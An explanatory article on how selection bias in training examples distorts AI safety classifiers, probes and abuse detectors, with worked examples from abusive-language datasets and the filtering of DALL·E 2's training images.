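# Selection bias in the training data of AI safety classifiers

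## What a classifier learns from the examples chosen for it

A safety classifier is a model that separates harmful text, images or AI behaviour from harmless cases. Developers train it on examples labelled as positives or negatives. Positives are examples of what they want to detect, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a record of an AI system deceiving its user. Negatives are examples of anything else. The trained classifier scores each new case, and the system blocks the case or sends it for review if the score is above a threshold the operator has set. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the training examples and the cases the classifier will score in use, caused by how the developers chose the examples.

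AI companies use safety classifiers at several points. Some screen what users type and what a model writes back. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a pair that the AI company Anthropic built to guard its Claude models against requests about chemical and similar weapons. One classifier scores the user's input, and the other scores the answer while the model is still writing it. A language model trained to do this labelling is called a guard model. Developers also use classifiers to remove harmful material from training data before a new model learns from it. Other classifiers monitor a model's behaviour after deployment. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained monitors to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic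 Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) also covers monitors that check whether an assistant followed its user's instruction.

Many of these monitors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations. Activations are the internal values the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the text and compares the average with the threshold. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probes that catch cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost less than 1/10,000 as much to run as a language model doing the same job.

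Training adjusts the weights so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible on the collected examples. Nothing in the procedure refers to harm. If every positive example came from a hacking forum and every negative example from a cookery site, a classifier that had only learned to recognise recipes would make no mistakes on that data, but it would probably flag ordinary programming questions.

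The AUC, a common summary of performance, offers little protection against this. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it averages over the negatives in the test set, it depends on which negatives are included. Suppose a classifier ranks a random positive above an easy negative 99.9% of the time and above a difficult one 70% of the time. If 5% of the test negatives are difficult and the rest are easy, its AUC is 0.984, but its AUC on the difficult ones alone is 0.70.

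Having few training examples also hurts performance much more on some tasks than on others. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, cutting the synthetic examples from 590 to 80 lowered the AUC of probes for high-stakes and harmful conversations by a few hundredths, while the probe for followed instructions lost up to 0.21. The order was the same with real examples, where the losses were 0.02 for harmful conversations, 0.06 for high-stakes ones and 0.18 for instructions, so artificial text alone does not explain the gap. The paper's title attributes the gap to coverage, meaning how much of the range of cases the examples include.

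### Four kinds of harmless example

The harmful class usually has a definition, because someone wrote down what the classifier is for. The harmless class is everything else, which is too much to collect in full. The negative definition is the rule for which examples may serve as negatives. It can allow four kinds of example, which overlap somewhat.

Some examples come from a written policy that lists what users may do. For their chemical-weapons classifier, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" consisting of two lists of rules. The harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. A language model then generated training examples from the lists. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, includes permitted contexts such as journalism, victim support and defensive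 analysis in each rule. It objects that the usual fixed list of harm categories labels data but never specifies where the boundary between harmful and harmless content lies.

Negatives can also come from ordinary data that people have read and judged harmless. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) examines a collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, some chosen at random and some written by users whom Wikipedia had blocked. Ten crowd workers judged each comment, and the majority vote labeled 144,324 comments normal and 15,362 toxic. Such negatives have the wording of real users and the subject matter of the site they came from, which here includes a lot about editing Wikipedia.

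Because reading costs money, a developer may treat ordinary data as harmless without checking it. Most of it is harmless, because harm is rare. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cite surveys in which abuse made up 0.1% to 3% of randomly collected tweets, and 0.001% to 8% of content depending on the platform. Ten thousand unchecked posts would contain 10 abusive ones at a rate of 0.1% and 800 at a rate of 8%, all labelled harmless, which would train the classifier to let them through.

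The last kind is the hard negative, a harmless example that shares words, topic or form with harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues had security experts collect harmless requests that look like attacks, including a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax data breach worked. They also generated long conversations about security that never turn malicious. Sharma and colleagues, however, left the output of their automated attack generator out of one training set because its supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise.

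A negative example can still be a harmful request. A request for help with a bank robbery is a negative for the chemical-weapons classifier, because the classifier isn't meant to detect robbery.

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the policy negatives by retraining their classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, while keeping a fixed pool of benign material. The versions trained with the harmless list were over 40% more robust to attacks. The researchers' likely explanation involves the threshold, which the developers set so that harmless queries pass. If a classifier for chemical weapons gives school chemistry a high score, the developers have to raise the threshold, and more attacks then score below it. Removing the examples also left less training data, which may account for some of the loss in robustness. A second test split the harmless list into harmful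 topics outside chemistry, harmless chemistry and harmless topics outside chemistry. Removing any of these groups lowered performance, most clearly for the classifier that scores outputs.

### The selection formula

Let *x* stand for everything the classifier can use about an example: its words, or the activations they produce. Among the cases the classifier will meet, every *x* has true odds of harm, which are the probability that it is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. The collected data have odds of their own, and the two differ by one factor:

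$$\text{odds in the collected data} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid x, \text{harmful})}{P(\text{selected} \mid x, \text{harmless})}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule. Among selected examples with features *x*, the probability of harm is P(selected | *x*, harmful) × P(harmful | *x*) / P(selected | *x*). The probability of harmlessness has the same form and denominator. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the denominator and leaves the original odds of harm multiplied by the factor P(selected | *x*, harmful) / P(selected | *x*, harmless). Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, a paper on data in which one class is rare, write the formula in logarithms, which turns the factor into an added term, and point out that the formula holds whether or not that term depends on *x*.

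If the ratio is the same for every *x*, the damage is usually slight. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and that a developer keeps every harmful prompt and one in 999 of the harmless ones. The two classes are then equal in size, and the ratio is 999 for every prompt. A prompt that the classifier rates 90% likely to be harmful has odds of 9 in the collected data but 9/999 in traffic, a true probability of about 0.9%. Correcting the probabilities doesn't change how the prompts are ranked, so the developer only has to move the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general rule for such adjustments, which holds if the mix of examples among the negatives stays the same when their number changes.

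The second condition is that the model can express the true relationship, which Fithian and Hastie illustrate with an invented disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A logistic regression with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history cannot express that reversal, so it estimates a single effect of oatmeal for everyone. Fitting it to the whole population gives an estimate that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4, since only people with a family history have risks large enough to matter to the fit. Fitting it to equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives a factor of 0.44, so oatmeal appears to protect against the disease, even though the sampling ratio was constant. A linear probe can be a logistic regression on activations, so it can have the same problem.

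The problem is more serious when the ratio varies with *x*. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where it depends on a person's group. One of its examples is the Dutch tax administration's system for choosing which recipients of child benefit to audit. The system's data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same fraud. In safety data, a prompt's topic or wording can take the place of the group. The odds are then too high for some topics and too low for others, and no single threshold corrects both. However, *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) shows that a developer who knows each example's chance of selection can reweight the data to correct the bias.

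### What one word contributes

In one group of Wikipedia comments that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko analysed, "die" and "kill" were the most frequent content words in the offensive messages. People also use "kill" inoffensively, as when they talk about killing weeds or a frozen computer program.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 harmful examples, 300 of which contain the word "kill", and 1,000 negatives from general chat, three of which do. The word is 100 times as common in the harmful examples (30%) as in the negatives (0.3%), so its presence multiplies the odds of harm by 100. A question about how to kill a frozen program starts with those raised odds, before the classifier accounts for the other words.

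Adding 150 harmless prompts that contain the word raises its count to 153 of 1,150 negatives, or 13.3%, and lowers the multiplier to 0.30/0.133, about 2.3. Because the word is now much weaker evidence of harm, the classifier has to learn something else that separates the two sets, such as what the user wants to kill. Adding 150 prompts from general chat instead would have left the multiplier near 100, because the word would have appeared in only three or four of the 1,150 negatives.

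Neither figure is necessarily correct. Suppose the positives are representative and 2% of the harmless prompts in actual traffic contain "kill". The true multiplier is then 15. The first collection overstates it nearly sevenfold, and the second understates it by about the same factor. In terms of the selection formula, harmless prompts containing the word were too unlikely to enter the data when it came from general chat, and too likely once the extra batch was added. Adding hard negatives is also a form of selection, and a developer who does it deliberately may still add too many or too few.

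### False alarms when harm is rare

The base rate is the share of positives among the cases a classifier is used on, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives it flags. Suppose a classifier is run on 1,000,000 prompts with a base rate of 0.1%, so 1,000 are harmful, and it catches 950 of those, or 95%. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, and about 9% of its alarms are true. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, it flags 999 harmless prompts, and about 49% of its alarms are true.

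Changing the test set can change a classifier's false-positive rate roughly tenfold. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of the experts' hard negatives and 11.5% of the harmless conversations about security. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers had a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26% on those from the much harder GPQA.

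Including easy benchmarks in an average can therefore make a detector's false-alarm rate look lower than it would be in use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts on average over seven benchmarks. It made no false alarms on two of them, which consist of programming tasks and school mathematics. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions and probably the closest of the seven to what people ask a chatbot, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 6.1% depending on the underlying language model. The version built on Mistral-7B flagged 1.4% of benign prompts on average but 6.1% on Alpaca. If it caught 95% of the harmful prompts in the million above, about 6% of its alarms would be true at a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and under 2% at a rate of 6.1%.

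A false-alarm rate measured only on hard negatives would instead be too high, since few users ask about the Equifax breach. The operator needs an average weighted by how common each kind of prompt is in traffic. If one harmless prompt in twenty resembled the experts' hard negatives, the overall rate for Kramár and colleagues' probe would be 1.0% instead of 0.7%, and a third of the false alarms would come from those prompts. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds with such proportions in mind, giving a weight of 50 to a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, 5 to a missed attack and 2 to a false alarm on a hard negative. They consider an occasional mistake on a hard negative acceptable, though professional network defenders may disagree.

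Operators can refuse fewer harmless queries by not acting on the first alarm. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm by the probe uses some computation but does not by itself cause a refusal. In a month of traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. That figure is an average over all users' harmless queries, so it does not show how often the system refused those from chemists.

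### Labelling error, shortcuts and leakage

Selection bias concerns which examples are in the data, while labelling error is a wrong label on one of them. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged pairs of a prompt and a model's response, and one marked 161 pairs as harmful while the other marked 103. They disagreed mostly about malicious prompts that had received safe responses, and collecting more pairs would not have resolved that disagreement.

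Selection bias and labelling error also distort probabilities differently, as Favier and colleagues prove. Selection multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful, so a kind of prompt that is never harmful keeps a probability of zero. Labelling error that depends only on the true label makes the observed probability a linear function of the true one. If annotators mark 5% of harmless prompts as harmful and miss 10% of the harmful ones, a true probability *p* appears in the data as 0.05 + 0.85*p*, so a kind of prompt that is never harmful appears to be harmful 5% of the time.

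Selection bias is a common cause of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the collected data but not when the classifier is in use. In the Wikipedia comments, topics such as page edits and deletions account for 58% of normal comments and 18% of toxic ones. Because these topics take up so much of the normal set, general conversation makes up only 24% of normal comments, against 48% of toxic ones. Knowing that a comment is general conversation therefore doubles the odds that it is toxic. In the Twitter data that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used for comparison, the same general topics make up 51% of normal tweets and 58% of abusive ones, which raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1, so what a classifier could learn from general topics on Wikipedia would barely help it detect abuse on Twitter.

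Leakage is overlap between training and test data. It inflates test scores without changing the classifier. Kramár and colleagues had to guard against it when they built very long test prompts by surrounding short coding queries with code from public repositories. They took the queries from their evaluation data. If they had used queries from the training data, they would have tested the probe on requests it was trained on, padded with several hundred thousand tokens of code. A search for identical prompts would have missed this overlap, because only a measure of similarity can match a padded prompt to its original.

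## Abusive-language data sets collected by keyword

Abuse is rare in random samples of tweets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cite rates of 0.1% to 3%, so a team in the 2010s that wanted 5,000 abusive tweets to train a detector would have had to label between about 170,000 and 5 million random tweets. Most teams instead searched for words, topics or users that they expected to lead to abuse, and labelled the results. The experiments on these data sets date from 2016 to 2020 and used classifiers far smaller than current guard models, so the error rates are historical. The experiments are still useful because the researchers could often trace an error to a particular decision about which posts to collect.

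### Two collections of tweets

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and terms about minorities. From the results, they chose 17 search terms and noted a few prolific users. The terms included slurs and names of controversies, such as "gamergate" and "notallmen". One, "MKR", stood for the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. Waseem and Hovy retrieved 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

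The harmless class therefore consisted of tweets from the same searches that were neither sexist nor racist. Waseem and Hovy saw this as an advantage because it gave them inoffensive tweets containing sensitive words, including one that argued against banning Muslims from entering a country. Many of their negatives are therefore hard negatives. However, the searches were unlikely to return ordinary conversation. Tweets that are neither sexist nor racist can also still be harmful, and Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko left this class out of their own test set because it mixes benign tweets with other kinds of abuse.

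Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, started from a random sample instead. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They drew about 70,000 of the remaining tweets at random and added 10,000 that automatic sentiment analysis had scored as strongly negative and that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive words. Crowd workers then labelled each tweet abusive, hateful, spam or normal, with "normal" covering everything the other labels did not.

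This method is called boosted random sampling. When Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 tweets from each part, abusive tweets from the boosted part made up about 35% of the combined set, and abusive and hateful tweets from the random part made up about 4%. The harmless class is mostly ordinary tweets, with some angry or foul-mouthed ones from the boosted part.

### Football as a sign of sexism

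In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained the same simple text classifier on six data sets, including both of these. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags. They averaged F1 over the abusive and harmless classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Researchers expected a classifier to score low on data sets where much of the abuse is implicit, meaning it is expressed through sarcasm or stereotypes rather than abusive words. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's set contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words, compared with 76% in Founta and colleagues' set. The classifier nevertheless scored 80.5 on Waseem and Hovy's set, about nine points more than on either of the other two data sets with a lot of implicit abuse.

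Wiegand and colleagues found the reason by listing the words most strongly associated with abuse in each data set. In Founta and colleagues' set these were mostly swear words and insults, but in Waseem and Hovy's they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football. A harmless tweet about football had almost no chance of matching one of the 17 search terms, so P(selected | *x*, harmless) in the selection formula was close to zero for football, and the word looked like strong evidence of abuse.

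Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier on 500 new random tweets containing "football" or "sport". At most about 5% of them were abusive, but the classifier flagged 70%, including at least 68% of the harmless ones. Removing 25 such topic words from the data lowered the F1 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. Splitting such data at random puts tweets by the same person in both the training and the test set, which is a form of leakage. A classifier can then score well by recognising one person's style and favourite subjects. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random tweets that contain the misleading words.

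Testing on a different data set removes the benefit of such accidents. The table gives F1 scores for three of the six sets, one of which is an extended version of the Wikipedia comments that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used.

| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia comments | Tested on Founta and colleagues' tweets | Tested on Waseem and Hovy's tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
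| Founta and colleagues' tweets | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Classifiers trained on either of the two sets that began with random samples work well on the other, even though one set comes from Wikipedia and the other from Twitter. But some of the drop for Waseem and Hovy's set probably comes from its labels, which cover only sexism and racism. A classifier trained on that set isn't trained to flag a personal insult that Founta and colleagues' workers marked as abusive.

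The text in the six sets also comes from different sources, so it is hard to tell how much the sampling itself matters. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both kinds of sampling to the same source. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from the Wikipedia comments, some at random and some by searching for contentious topics such as immigration and feminism, and did the same with 1.8 million posts from the commenting platform Civil Comments. Sampling by topic lowered the F1 for abusive posts from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia and from 33.7 to 28.9 on Civil Comments.

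Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling. Their results support this, since the two random samples differ by 32 points and the sampling methods by at most 14. Part of the 14 points may also come from the lower share of abuse in the Wikipedia topic samples, 6.2% against 9.5%. However, their experiment tested a milder bias than the one in Waseem and Hovy's set, because they searched for a broad list of topics and their method would not have let three accounts supply most of the abuse.

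### Changing topic and class ratio separately

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko wanted to know which property of the Wikipedia comments determined how well a classifier worked on other data. They trained BERT, a language model that was then a standard choice for text classification, on those comments. They tested it on the sexist and racist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's data set and the abusive, hateful and normal tweets from Founta and colleagues' data set.

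They first kept all the toxic comments and varied the number of normal ones. With more normal comments in training, the classifier missed more abuse and raised fewer false alarms. The overall F1 hardly changed, from 0.896 with equal classes to 0.899 with about ten normal comments for each toxic one, so an operator looking only at F1 would not have noticed that the two classifiers made different kinds of mistakes. Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with the classes kept equal, made no difference to the average accuracies.

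Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, to sort the comments into 20 topics. They judged eleven of these to be specific to Wikipedia. A classifier trained only on comments from the Wikipedia topics flagged many more of the normal tweets than classifiers trained on other topics, although the training sets had the same size and class ratio. Its harmless examples were overwhelmingly about editing Wikipedia, so it classified much other text as toxic.

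They then went back to the full data and removed the Wikipedia topics, first from the harmless class only and then from both classes. The table gives the share of each kind of tweet that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Test tweets | All comments | Wikipedia topics removed from the harmless class | Wikipedia topics removed from both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
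| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing 58% of the harmless comments changed the class ratio from about nine to one to about four to one. Judging by the first experiment, that change alone should have caught more abuse but raised more false alarms. Instead, accuracy on normal tweets rose slightly, which is why Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute the improvement to topic. The gains are only a few points, and the row for racist tweets is close to a test on one person's writing, because those tweets come largely from a single prolific account in Waseem and Hovy's data. The saving in labour is more certain. The topic model doesn't need labels, so a team could have discarded 54% of the comments before paying anyone to read them, and F1 on Wikipedia itself would have stayed at 0.89.

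### Identity words

A classifier built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in its training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and their odds of being toxic were about 13 times the odds for comments overall. "Homosexual" and "queer" were also several times as common in toxic comments as overall, while "atheist" and "heterosexual" were not.

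Dixon and colleagues then added harmless text containing the affected words until the share of toxic examples for each word matched the share in the whole data set. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages, equal to less than 4% of the original data. As a control, they trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 article passages chosen at random.

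To measure the effect, they generated 77,000 test sentences by putting identity words into templates, half of them harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and half toxic ("I hate all ___"). For each word they computed the gap between its false-positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The sum was 74.1 for the original classifier, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the version with the chosen passages. These sums presumably cover all ten trained copies of each classifier, because with about 50 identity words a single copy couldn't produce a sum above 50. If so, the average gap fell from roughly 15 percentage points to just over 10.

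The corresponding sum for missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7, and the AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after). The control shows that adding harmless text had no effect unless it contained the right words. Templates are a narrow test, though, because a classifier could improve on "I am a gay person" and still flag a longer comment about gay marriage.

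### African-American English

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, looked at dialect instead of single words. They trained a classifier on each of five Twitter data sets and ran it on tweets from users whose language resembled that of either black or white neighbourhoods in the United States. An earlier project had estimated this resemblance from tweet locations and census data. The classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' set labelled 17.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of the white-aligned tweets as abusive, and 11.1% and 6.1% as hateful. The largest ratios came from a set that Davidson had helped to build in 2017. The classifier trained on it labelled 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets as offensive.

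These are flagging rates rather than false-positive rates because nobody had labelled the new tweets for abuse. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of tweets may contain different amounts of abuse. As a partial check, they compared only tweets containing a variant of the n-word ending in "-a", which African Americans typically use without hostility, and then only tweets containing a common sexist insult. The classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data flagged nearly every tweet with either word as abusive or hateful, whoever wrote it.

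The n-word variant and the insult can together account for only about 3 of the 15 percentage points by which the classifier's total flagging rates differ between black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. The n-word variant occurs in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and the insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. The rest of the gap must come from other words or from real differences in abuse. Davidson and colleagues suspect that harmless features of the dialect contribute, but they did not examine which features the classifiers used.

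A disparity like this can arise when researchers choose the tweets or when annotators label them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists both as possible origins of bias in toxicity classifiers, along with the mix of users who post. In the 2017 set, the choice of tweets clearly contributed. Its builders searched Twitter with a crowdsourced list of hate terms, and some listed terms associated with African-American English were more common there than the others. The search therefore returned many tweets in African-American English, nearly all containing a listed term, but few of the everyday tweets that would have shown the dialect to be harmless.

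The best evidence on annotation comes from an experiment by Sap and colleagues, described by Razo and Kübler. Annotators labelled fewer tweets in African-American English as abusive when they had been prompted to consider the dialect and race of a tweet's author. Because the tweets were the same, sampling cannot explain the difference, and collecting more tweets would not correct this kind of labelling error.

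In a finished data set, it is hard to separate bias caused by sampling from bias caused by annotation. Seven eighths of Founta and colleagues' set was sampled at random, yet its disparities were the second largest of the five sets. The cause could be the other eighth, which was selected to include more abuse, partly with the same list of hate terms as the 2017 set. The annotation could also be responsible, since 48% of the annotators were from Venezuela and nobody checked how well the annotators understood American dialects. Relabelling by experts might not remove the disparities, since a classifier trained on tweets labelled by anti-racism and feminist activists still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

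All five classifiers used counts of words and short phrases. Davidson and colleagues note that a more sophisticated model could reduce the bias or make it worse. Modern guard models are pretrained on far more African-American English, which should help them with context. But training them to detect abuse using labels that penalise the dialect could still teach them to penalise it.

### When the association is real

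Abuse does contain more slurs and swearing than ordinary conversation, so a classifier that ignored them would lose useful evidence. The results on profanity support this. In the most explicit of Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's 20 topics, 97% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic. About 12% of the abusive tweets fell under the same topic, and the classifier caught all of them. It also wrongly flagged 74% of the normal tweets there, but only 0.1% of normal tweets were in that topic, so these errors made up about 2% of its false alarms.

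Some of this agreement is built into the labels. Founta and colleagues gave their workers a definition of abusive language that mentions profanity and includes language that shows "intense emotion", so a worker could reasonably have marked a cheerful tweet full of swearing as abusive. The false alarms also don't fall evenly across groups of speakers. Two of the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the data set are forms of the n-word ending in "-a" or "-as", and a word can be good evidence of abuse across all tweets even if most of its false alarms come from one group's tweets.

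The link between football and sexism came from Waseem and Hovy's searches and would disappear in a random sample, but Wikipedia users may well have used "gay" as an insult often enough to make the word real evidence of toxicity there. If so, Dixon and colleagues removed a true association along with a false one when they gave each identity word the same share of toxic examples as the whole data set. They did so on purpose, because they count any difference in performance between identity words as unintended bias, whatever its origin. A developer who only wants accurate probabilities would have to stop adding non-toxic examples earlier.

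Boosted random sampling is a compromise between finding enough abuse and keeping the harmless class realistic. Because most of the harmless tweets are random, words like "football" keep roughly the weight they have in ordinary use. The abusive tweets are less representative because most were collected using a list of offensive words. Abuse without such words could come only from the random part, which contains little abuse of any kind. Wiegand and colleagues could not tell whether explicit abuse predominates in such sets because it does on social media or because annotators overlook subtler abuse. *Implicitly abusive language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) argues that existing data sets make implicit abuse hard to learn and need a different design.

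A team that combines random and boosted posts should record which group each post came from. It can then estimate the base rate and the false-positive rate from the random posts alone, and use the boosted posts only to train the classifier and to test it on explicit abuse.

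## The filters and duplicate removal behind DALL·E 2

When a developer filters training data with a classifier, the classifier's mistakes become selection bias in the next model's data. OpenAI described such a case in a 2022 post about DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training it, the company removed images of graphic violence and sexual content, gave some of the remaining images extra weight, and deleted near-duplicates.

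### Labelling the classifier's mistakes

OpenAI's staff first wrote a specification of the images they wanted to detect, then collected a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. So few negative examples cannot represent all the harmless images on the internet, so the staff added more in two ways. Both were forms of active learning, in which people use the current classifier to help choose which images to label next.

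One method was to label images that the classifier had flagged. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch nearly all positives, which also produced many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the images are violent or sexual, and that the classifier flags all of these and 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 flagged images, about 92 are positives and 908 are harmless images that it misclassified. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 990 harmless images, but the classifier would already be right about 891 of them.

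Retraining on these hard negatives lowers the false-positive rate, and nobody has to guess what will confuse the classifier. If Waseem and Hovy had labelled what a first classifier flagged in a random sample of tweets, they would probably have found the harmless tweets about football. Labellers also don't have to look at many violent or sexual images. But the method does not find positives the classifier misses, because images that score below the threshold never reach a labeller.

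To find missed positives, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled images, and tested each version on the rest. They then searched the unlabelled images for ones similar to the positives that the versions tended to miss, and had people label the results. Retraining on these reduces the number of misses. However, because the search starts from labelled positives, it is unlikely to find a kind of violent image that the labelled set lacks. It also does little about false alarms on images that look nothing like the known positives.

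Neither method produces a random sample, so the error rate on the labelled images doesn't show how often the finished filter is wrong on the whole collection.

### Removing 5% of the images

OpenAI chose final thresholds that would remove nearly all the bad images, even though they would also remove many good ones. It reasoned that a model can later learn new things from more data, but that it is hard to make a model forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data set, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy. To test the effect of filtering, the team trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompts asked for it.

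A more recent experiment suggests that stricter filtering discards many more images for a relatively small further reduction in unsafe output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on different versions of a collection of about 8 million synthetic images. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, including 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. A safety classifier had flagged 1.2% of the original collection, and the model trained on all of it produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time. Removing the flagged images lowered this rate to 16.6%. Keeping only images that four classifiers all labeled safe removed another 14.7% of the collection and lowered the rate to 13.6%.

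Removing the first 1.2% of images lowered the share of unsafe outputs by four percentage points, and removing the next 14.7% lowered it by another three. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from removing the flagged images, but their quality scores are averages that would not reveal a change in who appears in the pictures.

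### Fewer women

OpenAI noticed a change of that kind with the prompt "a ceo". The GLIDE copy trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the copy trained on filtered data produced almost only men. To measure the shift in the data, the team counted words in the captions, which the filters had not used. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by 8.5% (0.86/0.94 = 0.915), which seems too little to make female chief executives almost disappear. The generator may have exaggerated the imbalance in its data, or the filters may have removed a larger share of images of women in business settings than in other settings. OpenAI gives no image counts for the prompt, so the size of the change is uncertain.

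The company suggested two causes. The internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an error-free filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged harmless images of women as sexual more often than those of men. Since most of the removed images were harmless, false positives could account for much of the gap.

Other classifiers do make that mistake. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three widely used detectors of sexual images ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work"). The detectors wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people. But the direction of the gender bias varies between models. Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) compared the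 false-positive rates of several moderation systems, including newer ones that explain their decisions in words, and found that two were stricter with images of men and two with images of women.

Filters that select for quality can change the mix of people too. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter based on CLIP, a model used to measure how well images and texts match. From a pool of 12.8 billion images, the filter keeps the 30% that best match their captions. It excluded data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. It also excluded more often some groups that were already rare in the unfiltered pool, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification.

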